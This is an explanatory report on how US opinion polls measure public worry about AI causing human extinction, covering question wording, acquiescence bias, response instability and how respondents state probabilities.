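# Public worry about AI catastrophe in opinion polls: how deep and how stable it is

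## The polls, and how a poll answer is formed

Public worry about AI catastrophe, as pollsters measure it, is the fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause mass deaths or human extinction. In 2023, prominent AI researchers and heads of AI companies publicly voiced this fear together, and universities, news organisations and campaign groups have since regularly asked ordinary people whether they share it. Most of these polls are American, and their results depend heavily on exactly what pollsters ask.

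*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), a survey released in September, found that 73% of US adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (The Argument, 2026) covers registered voters in late May and early June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% put AI among their top two issues.

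All three figures can be true together. People insure their houses against fire without expecting one, and a voter who may name only two issues has to leave out others that matter to her. Still, the drop from 73 to 6 is steep for a question about human extinction, and several things could explain it. Some respondents may agree with almost any statement a pollster reads to them. Some may be guessing at a likelihood they cannot judge. Others may dislike AI in general and use any question about it to say so, or may be thinking of lost jobs and fraud when asked about survival. And some are presumably afraid of the catastrophe itself. Probably all of these contribute, but no single poll shows how much each does.

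### What the questions are about

Much of the polling draws on a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. Pollsters now call it the CAIS statement, and it reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

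The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement and explained that people found it hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the web forum LessWrong, expressed the hope of moving the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of views that people can express in public and still be taken seriously.

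The statement is broad enough for hundreds of people to sign, which makes it an awkward survey question. It gives no probability or date, and it does not say what people would have to give up to reduce the risk. One respondent may agree because she thinks extinction is likely, another because she thinks it is very unlikely but worth some effort to prevent, and a third because she heard "pandemics and nuclear war" and is against both. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, put the statement to 2,407 US adults within days of its release and estimated that 59% of the population agreed with it and 26% disagreed. From the same survey, it estimated that 68% worried "only a little bit" at most about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives. So the gap between agreement and everyday worry has existed since the statement came out. Rethink Priorities warned at the time that agreement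 might not carry over to specific policies.

Other pollsters use different terms, which vary in meaning. AI catastrophe means harm from AI on the scale of mass death or worse. Extinction, the death of all humans, is the extreme case. An engineered plague that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a catastrophe but far short of extinction. A "threat to humanity" or "to human survival" is vaguer than either term. One person will take it to mean that everyone dies, another that machines end up in charge. Something can also threaten human survival even if it is unlikely to end it.

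News coverage uses these terms even more loosely. In mid-September 2026, the firm Public First, polling for Politico, asked whether AI would destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% of adults thought this almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Blaze's summary, that more than half believe AI could wipe out humanity, is true only if one counts those who chose "moderate". The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* has the word "disaster" in its headline, but the Reuters/Ipsos result it reports concerns "serious harm to society", which could equally mean mass unemployment. That result is 73%, the same as the Quinnipiac University Poll figure, so a reader who saw both in the same month might easily take them for one finding.

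### Whom the pollsters reach

In a random sample, every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection, so statisticians can calculate how far the result is likely to be off by chance. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) describes a standing panel of this kind, for which the research institute NORC picks US households at random and tries to reach them by post, email, telephone and home visits. For a July survey, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had interviewers call randomly generated landline and mobile numbers. They reached 963 registered voters, giving a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 4.1 percentage points.

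A cheaper option is an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take online surveys, usually for small payments. Rethink Priorities drew its respondents from one such panel, Prolific. *AI Toplines* (2026), a June survey by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulating AI, drew its 1,007 likely voters from web panels.

Pollsters correct such samples by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. Rethink Priorities used a more elaborate method called multilevel regression and poststratification. A statistical model estimates how answers vary with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, and analysts then weight its predictions by each group's share of the national population. These methods correct only for imbalances that pollsters have measured. If people who answer online surveys are more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education,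 that bias remains and could affect the results on AI. Rethink Priorities checked for this by reweighting for how often people use the internet and saw little difference, though an online survey provides little information about people who are never online.

### From question to answer

Even a perfect sample doesn't show how a person arrives at the answer "somewhat concerned". In 1988 the psychologists Roger Tourangeau and Kenneth Rasinski divided the process into four steps: she works out what the question is about, recalls relevant thoughts, combines them into a judgement, and fits the judgement to the options on offer. The political scientists Zaller and Feldman drew on this account in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992) and stressed its main consequence, that the questionnaire can affect the result at every step.

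People can interpret a question about AI and human survival in different ways. "Future AI" may mean next year's chatbot or a machine of the next century. When they search their memories, they may recall a film, a headline, a cousin who lost work as a translator, or a letter to the landlord that ChatGPT improved. A later book by Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Rasinski divides the answering process into smaller steps, and the breakdown in Effortmark's *Book review* includes filling in missing details as part of the memory search. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so most of the details are missing. Finally, respondents must choose one of four answers, and those who feel vaguely uneasy may well settle on "somewhat".

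All this takes effort that people don't always make. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, acknowledges that the four-step model neglected respondents' motivation and the social conventions of an interview. Two other lines of research address these gaps. One studies "satisficing", in which respondents settle for the first passable answer, and the other treats an interview as a conversation in which people follow the usual courtesies.

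A respondent can go through all four steps without having had an opinion before the interviewer called. Zaller and Feldman began with the answers of Americans who were asked twice in 1980, in January and June, whether the country should try hard to get along with Russia and whether government should cut services to save money. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

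Philip Converse had found the same instability in surveys from the 1950s. In 1964 he argued that many respondents have no meaningful belief about the issue and choose an option out of politeness, almost at random. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. The worst case in Converse's data was a question about the roles of government and private business in fields such as housing and electric power. He estimated that less than a fifth of the electorate had real opinions on it.

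Random answering cannot by itself explain why 73% of respondents in the Quinnipiac University Poll were concerned. Extinction by AI is remote and abstract, so it seems likely to produce some non-attitudes, but people who answer at random split about evenly between "concerned" and "not concerned". If all of the 25% who said they were unconcerned were guessing, then about another 25% guessed the opposite way, which leaves 48 of the 73 points unexplained. Something else must have pushed many people in the same direction. It might be fear of AI, but it might also be a dislike of AI or a habit of saying yes.

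Zaller and Feldman describe a process that could shift people's answers. In their view, most people hold a jumble of "considerations" about an issue, each a reason for leaning one way or the other, and usually have some on both sides. They answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment, and whatever they have thought about lately comes to mind more easily. People who have thought a lot about the issue average over many considerations, but those who haven't, and who face a string of quick questions, may answer from only one.

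Their evidence comes from a 1987 study in which interviewers questioned 457 people in May, and 360 of them again in June, about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans. Interviewers asked half the respondents, right after they answered, what had gone through their minds, and had the other half talk about the issue before answering. Among those who talked first, roughly three quarters showed some conflict in what they said. In May, one teacher called emphatically for more government spending because the schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher had reasons both times, so the answers were hardly random, but a pollster who called only once would have recorded a firm supporter or a firm opponent, depending on the month.

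An earlier question in a poll can change people's answers as much as the passing of a month can. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman cite, 37% of Americans said they would allow communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% in another group, whom interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia.

The sampling model has weak points. In the 1987 study, people's remarks had an average correlation with their answers of about 0.7 when made just after the answer and 0.4 when made before it (1 would be a perfect match). But people who have just given an answer may be defending it, and Zaller and Feldman concede that the correlations do not prove that the thoughts caused the answers. Other psychologists hold that people often retrieve a judgement they made long ago. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, a later reassessment of his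 own book on the subject, Zaller stands by the sampling model but thinks he overemphasized the positions that people state in surveys after taking their cue from politicians and other elites. He also thinks he gave too little weight to opinions that elites cannot easily shape and that citizens may be unable to put into words. This matters for polls about AI because a respondent might be frightened but have little to say about why.

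If the sampling account is even roughly right, alarming news should raise alarm in polls for a while, whether or not anyone's lasting view has changed. September 2026 was full of such news. A researcher at the AI company Anthropic had publicly resigned over the danger to humanity, and 69% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times had followed news of the AI companies' calls for a slowdown. Quinnipiac University Poll published its 73% at the end of that month, whereas The Argument had finished its interviews by 3 June, so timing may explain some of the gap between their figures.

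### Five tests of depth

People who make up their answers partly on the spot cannot be sorted neatly into those who really fear AI catastrophe and those who don't. One can, however, change the conditions and see what happens to the answer. A worry is deep to the extent that it passes five tests:

1. It survives a change of format. The person gives much the same answer when the pollster offers two opposing views instead of one statement to agree with.
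2. It comes unprompted, in reply to a question that does not mention AI or does not mention catastrophe.
3. It is distinct from her other attitudes, and in particular from a general dislike of AI.
4. It outweighs something else she wants, such as a lower bill or the victory of her party.
5. It is still there later, when the news has moved on.

A hypothetical respondent, Dana, tells a pollster in March that she is somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity. Another pollster asks her to choose between "AI could end humanity" and "that danger is exaggerated", and she chooses the first. She gives both answers again in October. Her worry is consistent across question formats and over seven months, so it is not a non-attitude. But when someone asks what troubles her about the country, she mentions rent and health insurance, not AI, and she would not stop supporting a congressman she likes because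 of it. Her belief is stable but has low salience, the pollsters' word for how readily an issue comes to mind and how much it weighs against others.

Suppose instead that Dana watched a frightening documentary about AI last night. This morning she brings up AI before anyone asks and says she would vote on it. For a day or two, her worry outweighs her loyalty to the congressman, but by the summer she has forgotten the film and is no longer worried.

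An interview with Dana alone cannot show whether her worry about extinction is distinct from her other attitudes toward AI. She may be equally sure that AI will ruin schools and music and raise her electricity bill, in which case her answer about extinction could just reflect her general opinion of AI. To find out, researchers need to survey many people and check whether answers about extinction vary separately from answers about AI's other effects.

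Poll answers about AI should not be expected to be perfectly stable, since answers shift even on heavily covered issues. In January 1980 the Soviet Union had just invaded Afghanistan, and relations with Moscow were all over the news. Even so, about half of the Americans in that year's survey placed themselves differently on the question of Russia when they were interviewed again in June.

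## How question format and the habit of agreeing affect the results

Acquiescence bias is the habit of agreeing with a statement regardless of its content. It is an obvious concern in polls about AI catastrophe, because pollsters who use the CAIS statement show it to people and ask whether they agree. Pollsters count a respondent with this habit as worried about extinction, though she might have agreed just as readily that the danger is nonsense.

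### Why people agree

*Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (Hill and Roberts, 2023) lists three explanations for why people tend to agree with survey statements, taken from a 1981 book by the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser. The tendency may be a personality trait. It may be deference, since the interviewer seems to have some authority and contradicting them feels rude. Or it may be a shortcut for people who have no idea what to answer, because accepting a statement takes less effort than finding something wrong with it.

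The rule of thumb matters most for AI. Hill and Roberts expect the bias toward agreeing to be common when pollsters ask about things people have never come across, or about complicated matters outside their experience. Extinction by AI was probably both for most Americans in June 2023, when Rethink Priorities ran its poll.

According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, people are more likely to agree when an interviewer is present than when they fill in a questionnaire alone, as we would expect if deference plays a part. Less educated and less informed people also agree more than others. Rethink Priorities polled online, which removes most of the social pressure to agree but doesn't reduce the temptation to click through quickly.

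The link between education and agreeing with survey statements once misled research on the authoritarian personality. Early studies found that less educated Americans were more authoritarian, but they used only statements for which "agree" was the authoritarian answer. In *The American Voter* (1960), Angus Campbell and colleagues showed that less educated people had simply agreed more often.

Researchers measure the effect of a question's format with a split-ballot experiment, in which they give one wording to a random half of the sample and another to the rest. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, did this in 1974 with a question about women in politics. Half the respondents got a statement to agree or disagree with, and the other half got a balanced choice between two positions. Schuman and Presser reported that the format changed the answers. *Replication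 of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) reported that a repeat in 1982 produced broadly the same effect, with no detectable change in its size. When Pew Research Center tried both formats with one of its own questions about values, the two formats produced very different overall results and very different patterns of answers among people with more and less education. Pew now advises pollsters to offer a choice between alternative statements.

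Agree-disagree questions can also misclassify people who disagree for a reason the pollster didn't expect. A person who thinks AI is far more dangerous than any pandemic might disagree that it belongs "alongside" pandemics, and the pollster would then count her as unworried. One remedy is to ask people to rate the importance of the risk directly, for instance from "not at all important" to "extremely important". *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (2005) notes that more than five decades of research had documented acquiescence, but remarkably little had compared the quality of answers from the two formats.

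### What happens when researchers reverse the statement

Hill and Roberts put 53 questions about rumours, conspiracy theories and political facts to thousands of people in the United States and China. For each question, respondents randomly saw either the original statement or its opposite. For example, one group read that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and the other read that he had not. If nobody agreed out of habit, the share who called the endorsement true should match the share who called the denial false. On 52 of the 53 questions, more people appeared to hold the belief when they could express it by agreeing.

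Some of the gaps were very large. In late October 2016, the director of the FBI told Congress about newly found emails connected with Hillary Clinton's server. 64% of respondents appeared to believe this when the statement they were given affirmed it, but only 22% did when the statement denied it. On other questions, such as whether the Chinese government had made the coronavirus as a weapon, the American respondents' answers hardly depended on the wording. Paying people for correct answers did not remove the bias.

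A negated sentence may not be the exact opposite of the original, so Hill and Roberts looked separately at 35 questions where adding or removing "not" made an unambiguous opposite. The bias there was slightly larger. Only one question went the other way, about whether the government planned the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they suspect they phrased it poorly.

The correction of a mistake has helped separate a real habit of agreeing from people not reading the question. Hill and Roberts had originally reported that less educated people acquiesced more, as older research suggested they would. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, traced that result to 14 respondents whose education the survey company had recorded as −3105, its code for "none of the above". Without those 14, the most educated people acquiesced most. Hill and Roberts (2025) accepted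 this in a published correction, called it surprising, and stood by their main results.

Cruz and colleagues repeated the experiment on two online panels in August 2025. On Lucid, which Hill and Roberts had used for the questions at issue, the average gap between the two wordings was about 12 percentage points, and people who claimed a postgraduate degree again acquiesced most. On Bovitz's panel, which has a better record for quality, the gap was about 5 points and did not vary with education. The most likely explanation is that some of Lucid's "postgraduates" lied about their degrees and were clicking "true" without much thought.

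One of the new questions asked whether the city manager of Springfield, Ohio, had confirmed or denied receiving credible reports that immigrants there were eating people's pets, a rumour from the 2024 election campaign. The wording made no significant difference at any level of education on the Bovitz panel, but on Lucid it made a difference of nearly 25 points among self-declared postgraduates and no such difference among anyone else.

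So a good part of the apparent politeness in cheap online polls is carelessness or fraud. Attention checks, questions that catch people who aren't reading, only partly help, since the odd pattern persisted in weaker form among Lucid respondents who passed every check. Rethink Priorities also used attention checks, and kept 2,407 of the 2,503 people it sampled. It used the Prolific panel, which Cruz and colleagues did not test, so Prolific's rate of acquiescence might be close to that of either panel they did test.

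### A correction, with an example

If a pollster has asked both versions of a question, a little algebra gives a rough estimate of how many people agree out of habit. Suppose that a share *a* of the public agrees with whatever statement it sees, and that everyone else answers honestly. Among the honest respondents, a share *p* holds the belief. Total agreement with the statement is then

A = a + (1 − a)p

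When the pollster shows the reversed statement to a similar sample, the habitual agreers say yes again, and so do the honest respondents who don't hold the belief:

A′ = a + (1 − a)(1 − p)

Adding the two equations gives A + A′ = 1 + a, because *p* cancels out. It follows that

a = A + A′ − 1  and  p = (A − a)/(1 − a)

Suppose 70% of people agree with a statement and 45% agree with its opposite. The two figures add up to 115%, so 15% of people must be ready to agree with both. Out of 1,000 people, that makes 150 habitual agreers and 850 who answer honestly. Of the 700 who agree with the original statement, 550 answer honestly, which is about 65% of all honest respondents.

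Here a fairly large habit of agreeing raised the result by only five points. The inflation, A − p, equals a(1 − p), so it is small when most people already hold the belief and large when few do. With the same 15% of habitual agreers, a belief that 5% of honest people hold would poll at 19%. Acquiescence is a much bigger problem for research on fringe conspiracy theories than for research on statements that most people accept.

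This crude model leaves out people who answer "don't know" or take a neutral option. If many do, A and A′ add up to less and the formula understates the habit of agreeing. Hill and Roberts avoid this by comparing the share who agree with the original statement with the share who disagree with its reverse, counting "don't know" as not holding the belief in either case. The model also treats "somewhat agree" like "strongly agree", and it assumes that people either always acquiesce or never do, when many probably do so sometimes.

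The formula for *p* leaves out the habitual agreers, so it does not show what they believe. Hill and Roberts correct for acquiescence by averaging the results from the two wordings, which in effect counts half the habitual agreers as believers. In the invented example, the average of 70% and 55% is 62.5%. Both methods assume that the habit is equally strong for a statement and its opposite, which Hill and Roberts say they have not tested.

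### How much agreement with the CAIS statement is habit

Rethink Priorities reported no reversed version of the CAIS statement, so *a* has to come from elsewhere. The table shows what the 59% agreement in its poll would become under four assumptions, along with the 70% from a YouGov poll for AIPI, which put the same sentence to 1,001 US voters in July 2023. This report takes the YouGov figures from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

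| Assumed share who agree with anything | 59% becomes | 70% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (average on the Bovitz panel) | 57% | 68% |
| 12% (average on Lucid, 2025) | 53% | 66% |
| 15% (average on Lucid, 2020) | 52% | 65% |
| 28% (a question about accepting election results) | 43% | 58% |

These inputs are only illustrative because they all come from questions about American elections. The averages suggest that acquiescence added two to seven points to the 59%. The last row assumes more acquiescence, but its question may be the closest match in form because, like the CAIS statement, it concerns what ought to happen rather than whether something did. Hill and Roberts found that 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat, while only 52% disagreed that they "need not" accept one. Some of that gap may come from the difference between "should" and "need not". If all of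 it were acquiescence, and the CAIS statement drew as much, genuine agreement would fall below half.

Honest agreement would still exceed disagreement. In the poll by Rethink Priorities, 26% disagreed with the CAIS statement and 12% were neutral. Habitual agreers never disagree, so all of the 26% are honest. For honest agreement to be no more common than disagreement, 33% of the public would have to agree with anything, which is more than twice the highest of the averages. A single question can produce an effect that large, as the 42-point gap on the FBI director question shows, but that question asked people to recall a dated detail years later, and few could have known the answer. Acquiescence probably accounts for a minor part of the agreement, but determining how much would require putting the reversed statement to a random half of a sample.

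Rethink Priorities also asked the same people whether they supported or opposed the statement, and randomly varied which question came first. In this format, 58% supported it, 22% opposed it and 18% were neutral. This is a weak test of how deep the worry is, because a person who agrees with things out of habit will probably support them out of habit too, and someone who has just agreed with a statement has an obvious reason to say she supports it. The main difference between the formats was that opposition was four points lower than disagreement and the neutral group was six points larger, perhaps because opposing an effort to prevent extinction feels like a stronger act than disagreeing with a sentence about it.

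How a poll handles undecided people can affect its result as much as the habit of agreeing does. If Rethink Priorities had counted only people who agreed or disagreed, its figure would have been 69% instead of 59%, close to the 70% in the AIPI poll a month later. The two polls also used different panels and sampled different populations, so the 11-point gap between them is not evidence that opinion changed during June.

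Agreement with the same sentence differs much more between groups. Kestin and Soares cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it. They also asked people who had come to a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of the 89 whose answers they could match agreed before the talk began. The students are more informative, because people who attend such a talk are a special group. If no student agreed out of habit and voters held the same views as the students, half of all voters would have to be habitual agreers to raise agreement from 40% to 70%. Voters and Harvard students must therefore differ in what they think as well as in how readily they agree.

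In an older experiment, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans whether AI, robots, or "AI and robots", depending on the version they saw, were technologies that "require careful management". GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that 82% agreed and 6% disagreed overall, with no detectable difference between the three versions. But agreeing expressed caution in every version, so people who habitually agree would have said yes to any of them. The statement is also very hard to reject, since few people favour careless management of anything. The result is compatible with a considered view of AI, mild caution about all machinery, or a habit of agreeing.

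Americans looked less cautious than Europeans in the experiment largely because more of them were undecided. Zhang and Dafoe took their statement from a European Union survey in which 88% agreed. A smaller share of Americans agreed with it, but 12% of Americans answered "don't know", compared with 5% in the EU, according to the country figures in GovAI's *Appendix C*. Among people who gave an opinion, agreement was about 93% in both places.

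A better test of the CAIS statement would copy the misinformation questions in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. Those questions present two opposing claims, ask which is more likely to be true, and then ask how confident the respondent is. For AI, the claims might be "reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority" and "talk of human extinction from AI is exaggerated, and governments should concentrate on other problems". This format is also safer than adding a "not" to the original statement, because Pew Research Center warns that double negatives confuse people, and "mitigating the risk should not be a priority" is close to being one.

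### Questions with no statement to agree with

The Quinnipiac University Poll asked adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. This format avoids acquiescence in the strict sense because it doesn't ask anyone to agree with a statement. But a question that begins "how concerned are you" implies that there is something to be concerned about, and a cooperative person may go along with that.

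In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The question followed another that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and some people objected that this had put the idea into respondents' heads. YouGov therefore polled another 1,000 adult citizens without the earlier question. This time, people could first say that it was impossible for AI to end humanity, which 10% did, and AI was one of nine possible causes of extinction listed. In this second poll, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, so the total was 46% both times.

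That is good evidence that the 46% did not come from a leading questionnaire. The same poll is also a reason to be careful with scales of concern. Before mentioning any causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it named causes, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons, 66% about world war, 53% about a pandemic, 52% about climate change and 46% about AI. Anyone concerned that one of these will end the human race should also be concerned about the end of the human race, so the general figure should be at least as high as any of the specific ones.

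YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a detailed event more likely than a broader event that includes it. That may be slightly too strict, because being concerned about an event is different from thinking it likely. Someone might accept that humanity will die out one day, as other species have, and still be appalled at the thought of a nuclear war. A named cause also gives people something to picture. Concern is only three points higher for AI than in the general question, which might be chance, but it is 23 points higher for nuclear weapons. Any question that names AI as a cause of extinction probably raises reported concern in this way, though the effect seems to be small.

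Answers about the less plausible causes help show how much of the concern is indiscriminate. A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race, and 37% were concerned about an asteroid, but only one in ten were concerned about all nine causes. That tenth includes everyone who reports concern about whatever a pollster mentions, along with some people who sincerely worry about everything, so the largest possible value of *a* in the correction formula is 10%. Using that value reduces 46% to 40%. Most of those who said they were concerned about AI evidently made some distinction between threats.

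The two formats produced conflicting results for young people. YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Two months later, Rethink Priorities estimated that disagreement with the CAIS statement was highest among people aged 18 to 24. Acquiescence does not explain this well, because Hill and Roberts found more of it among younger people, which should have raised their agreement. Young people may worry more about extinction but be less willing to endorse a list of global priorities drawn up by others. A pollster who used only one of these questions could get the relationship between age and worry backwards.

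Balanced wording does not always change a result. In the same poll, YouGov randomly gave respondents one of three questions about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. When the question cited neither side, 57% supported a pause. Support was 61% when it cited technology leaders who feared profound risks, and 60% when it also cited critics who thought those fears overblown. Each group had only about 330 people, so differences of this size could easily be chance. The version citing only the leaders had drawn 69% support in the larger poll earlier that month, shortly after those leaders published their letter. That eight-point difference between two polls using the same wording is larger than any difference between the three wordings.

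The results of forced-choice questions depend on which alternatives people are offered. The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans were the greater concern for 52% and AI agents for 33%, while 2% volunteered that there would be no harm. Most of the 25% who were unconcerned about human survival presumably still picked one of the two harms, since the question offered nothing milder.

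### What "could potentially threaten" lets in

The 73% in the Quinnipiac University Poll is 27 points above the 46% that YouGov found in 2023. The two polls used different samples, and more than three years of news separate them, so some of the increase may well be a real rise in worry. But the wording also differed. YouGov asked about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race", whereas Quinnipiac asked whether future AI "could potentially threaten human survival".

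"Threaten" is already vague, "could" requires only a possibility, and "potentially" weakens the claim further. "Future AI systems" sets no time limit. To be unconcerned, a person has to be fairly sure that no AI system will ever come close to endangering humanity, or not care if one does. Few AI researchers would claim that much certainty. Even without a habit of agreeing, someone who thinks the danger is remote can reasonably be "somewhat concerned", just as a homeowner insures against an unlikely fire.

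The 38% who were "very concerned" are harder to explain this way, although even they could be very concerned without thinking extinction likely. Pollsters have to ask about likelihood separately, and the answers can be much lower than the level of concern suggests. In the Rethink Priorities poll in which 59% agreed with the CAIS statement, the most common estimate of the chance of extinction was about 1%.

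## Estimates of the chance of extinction

Rethink Priorities asked US adults how likely it was, as a percentage, that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15% and the mean was 26%, while 13% of respondents answered exactly zero.

An invented sample of 15 people shows how all of this can be true at once. Sorted from lowest to highest, their answers in per cent are:

0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50, 50, 75, 95

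The most common of the 15 answers is 1%, though only three people gave it. The median is 15% and the mean is about 26%. People who think extinction very unlikely cluster at 0% and 1% because they have few whole numbers to choose from, while the other answers are spread over the rest of the scale. Rethink Priorities advises anyone reporting such results to show the whole distribution, because a newspaper could present 1%, 15% or 26% as what Americans think.

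### What people do with a percentage scale

Most respondents don't have a probability in mind, so they look for a number that matches an impression such as "unlikely" or "who knows". They tend to pick round numbers, including 50, which in everyday speech can also mean "I don't know".

In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) examined why too many survey respondents had answered 50 when asked for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. In two studies, they traced the excess to people who used 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", in the sense of having no idea. The excess disappeared when respondents had to choose from a printed list of probabilities instead of supplying their own number.

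In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances. The researchers expected a 50 to mean "don't know" more often than other answers did, especially among people with little education or a poor grasp of numbers. Pollsters could easily add the same follow-up to questions about AI.

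*What can we learn from the fifties?* points out that treating all these fifties like any other answer biases the averages. If both people who said 50 in the invented sample meant that they had no idea, removing them lowers the median from 15% to 10% and the mean from 26% to about 23%. But deleting every 50 would also be wrong, since some people do think the chances are even. *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) therefore looked at ways to redistribute only the surplus fifties.

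Questions that ask for a percentage measure very small probabilities poorly. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million has to type 0.0001, and few people think in such numbers. Most will put 1, or perhaps 0. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said that people who give a low number often do not know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000.

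This crowding affects the Rethink Priorities median less than one might expect. If the three people in the invented sample who said 1% meant one in a million, correcting their answers would leave the median at 15% and the mean at 26%. The median would fall to almost nothing only if people who said 15% or 20% also meant something tiny.

Some respondents who give a seemingly high estimate may not be alarmed. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, who was asked on a New York Times podcast, while she was chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction. As he recalls it, she said that she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk, and then settled on about 15%. Khan apparently meant this figure, which is also the median in the Rethink Priorities poll, to express a lack of alarm.

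People may also infer a high probability from other people's alarm. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* describes an October 2005 survey about pandemic flu, in which public health experts mostly put the chance that the virus would spread efficiently at around 10%. Technology experts, who were laypeople on this subject, gave higher figures. The article favours the explanation that they had seen how worried the health experts were and assumed that the probability must be high. But the health experts expected the disease to kill 15% of those who caught it, so a 10% chance was enough to worry about. Respondents to the Rethink Priorities poll were in a similar position, because the CAIS statement conveyed experts' alarm without giving a probability.

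### The tournament and its public surveys

The most striking evidence about such numbers comes from a side project of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament's 169 participants were either experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar dangers or "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions up to two years ahead. They estimated the chances of disasters and then spent months trying to persuade one another, with prizes for useful arguments.

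According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert's final estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6%, and the median superforecaster's was 1%. For extinction from AI, the AI experts' estimate fell from an initial 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%, which left the experts' figure about eight times as high.

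The institute also recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific and asked them some of the questions. They came mostly from Britain and the United States, according to Williams, who co-wrote one of the institute's accounts. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians.

The researchers then surveyed the same sample again with a different question. They showed people ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each disaster.

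| Group and method | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, percentages | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, percentages | 1% | 0.38% |
| College graduates, percentages | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, odds with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

When graduates gave odds instead of percentages, their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 750,000 times smaller for any cause and 600,000 times smaller for AI. Taken literally, the percentages made extinction by AI 6,000 times as likely as a given person's death by lightning, while the odds made it a hundredth as likely.

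### Odds or examples

The institute changed the answer format and the list of examples at the same time, so its surveys cannot show which change caused the fall. People see odds mostly in connection with lotteries and freak accidents, whereas they see percentages in election forecasts, where the numbers are seldom tiny. Giving a much smaller probability as "1 in X" also takes only a few more zeros. The examples showed people what small probabilities look like and may also have suggested that the researchers expected a small answer.

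A later test suggests that the examples influenced people's answers. When the institute removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability still on offer. Karger was unsure whether they were badly miscalibrated or were just trying to say that they thought the risk was very low. This result about "several" people is loosely reported, but it suggests that some respondents were picking a position on the list rather than calculating odds.

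Separating the two causes would take four randomly chosen groups, two giving percentages and two giving odds, with only one group in each pair seeing examples. Readers of the institute's announcement proposed a variation in which one group would give percentages after seeing very unlikely examples and another would give odds after seeing only commonplace ones, the least likely being the 1-in-100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. If the estimates fell sharply only among people who had seen the unlikely examples, that would largely rule out the odds format as the cause.

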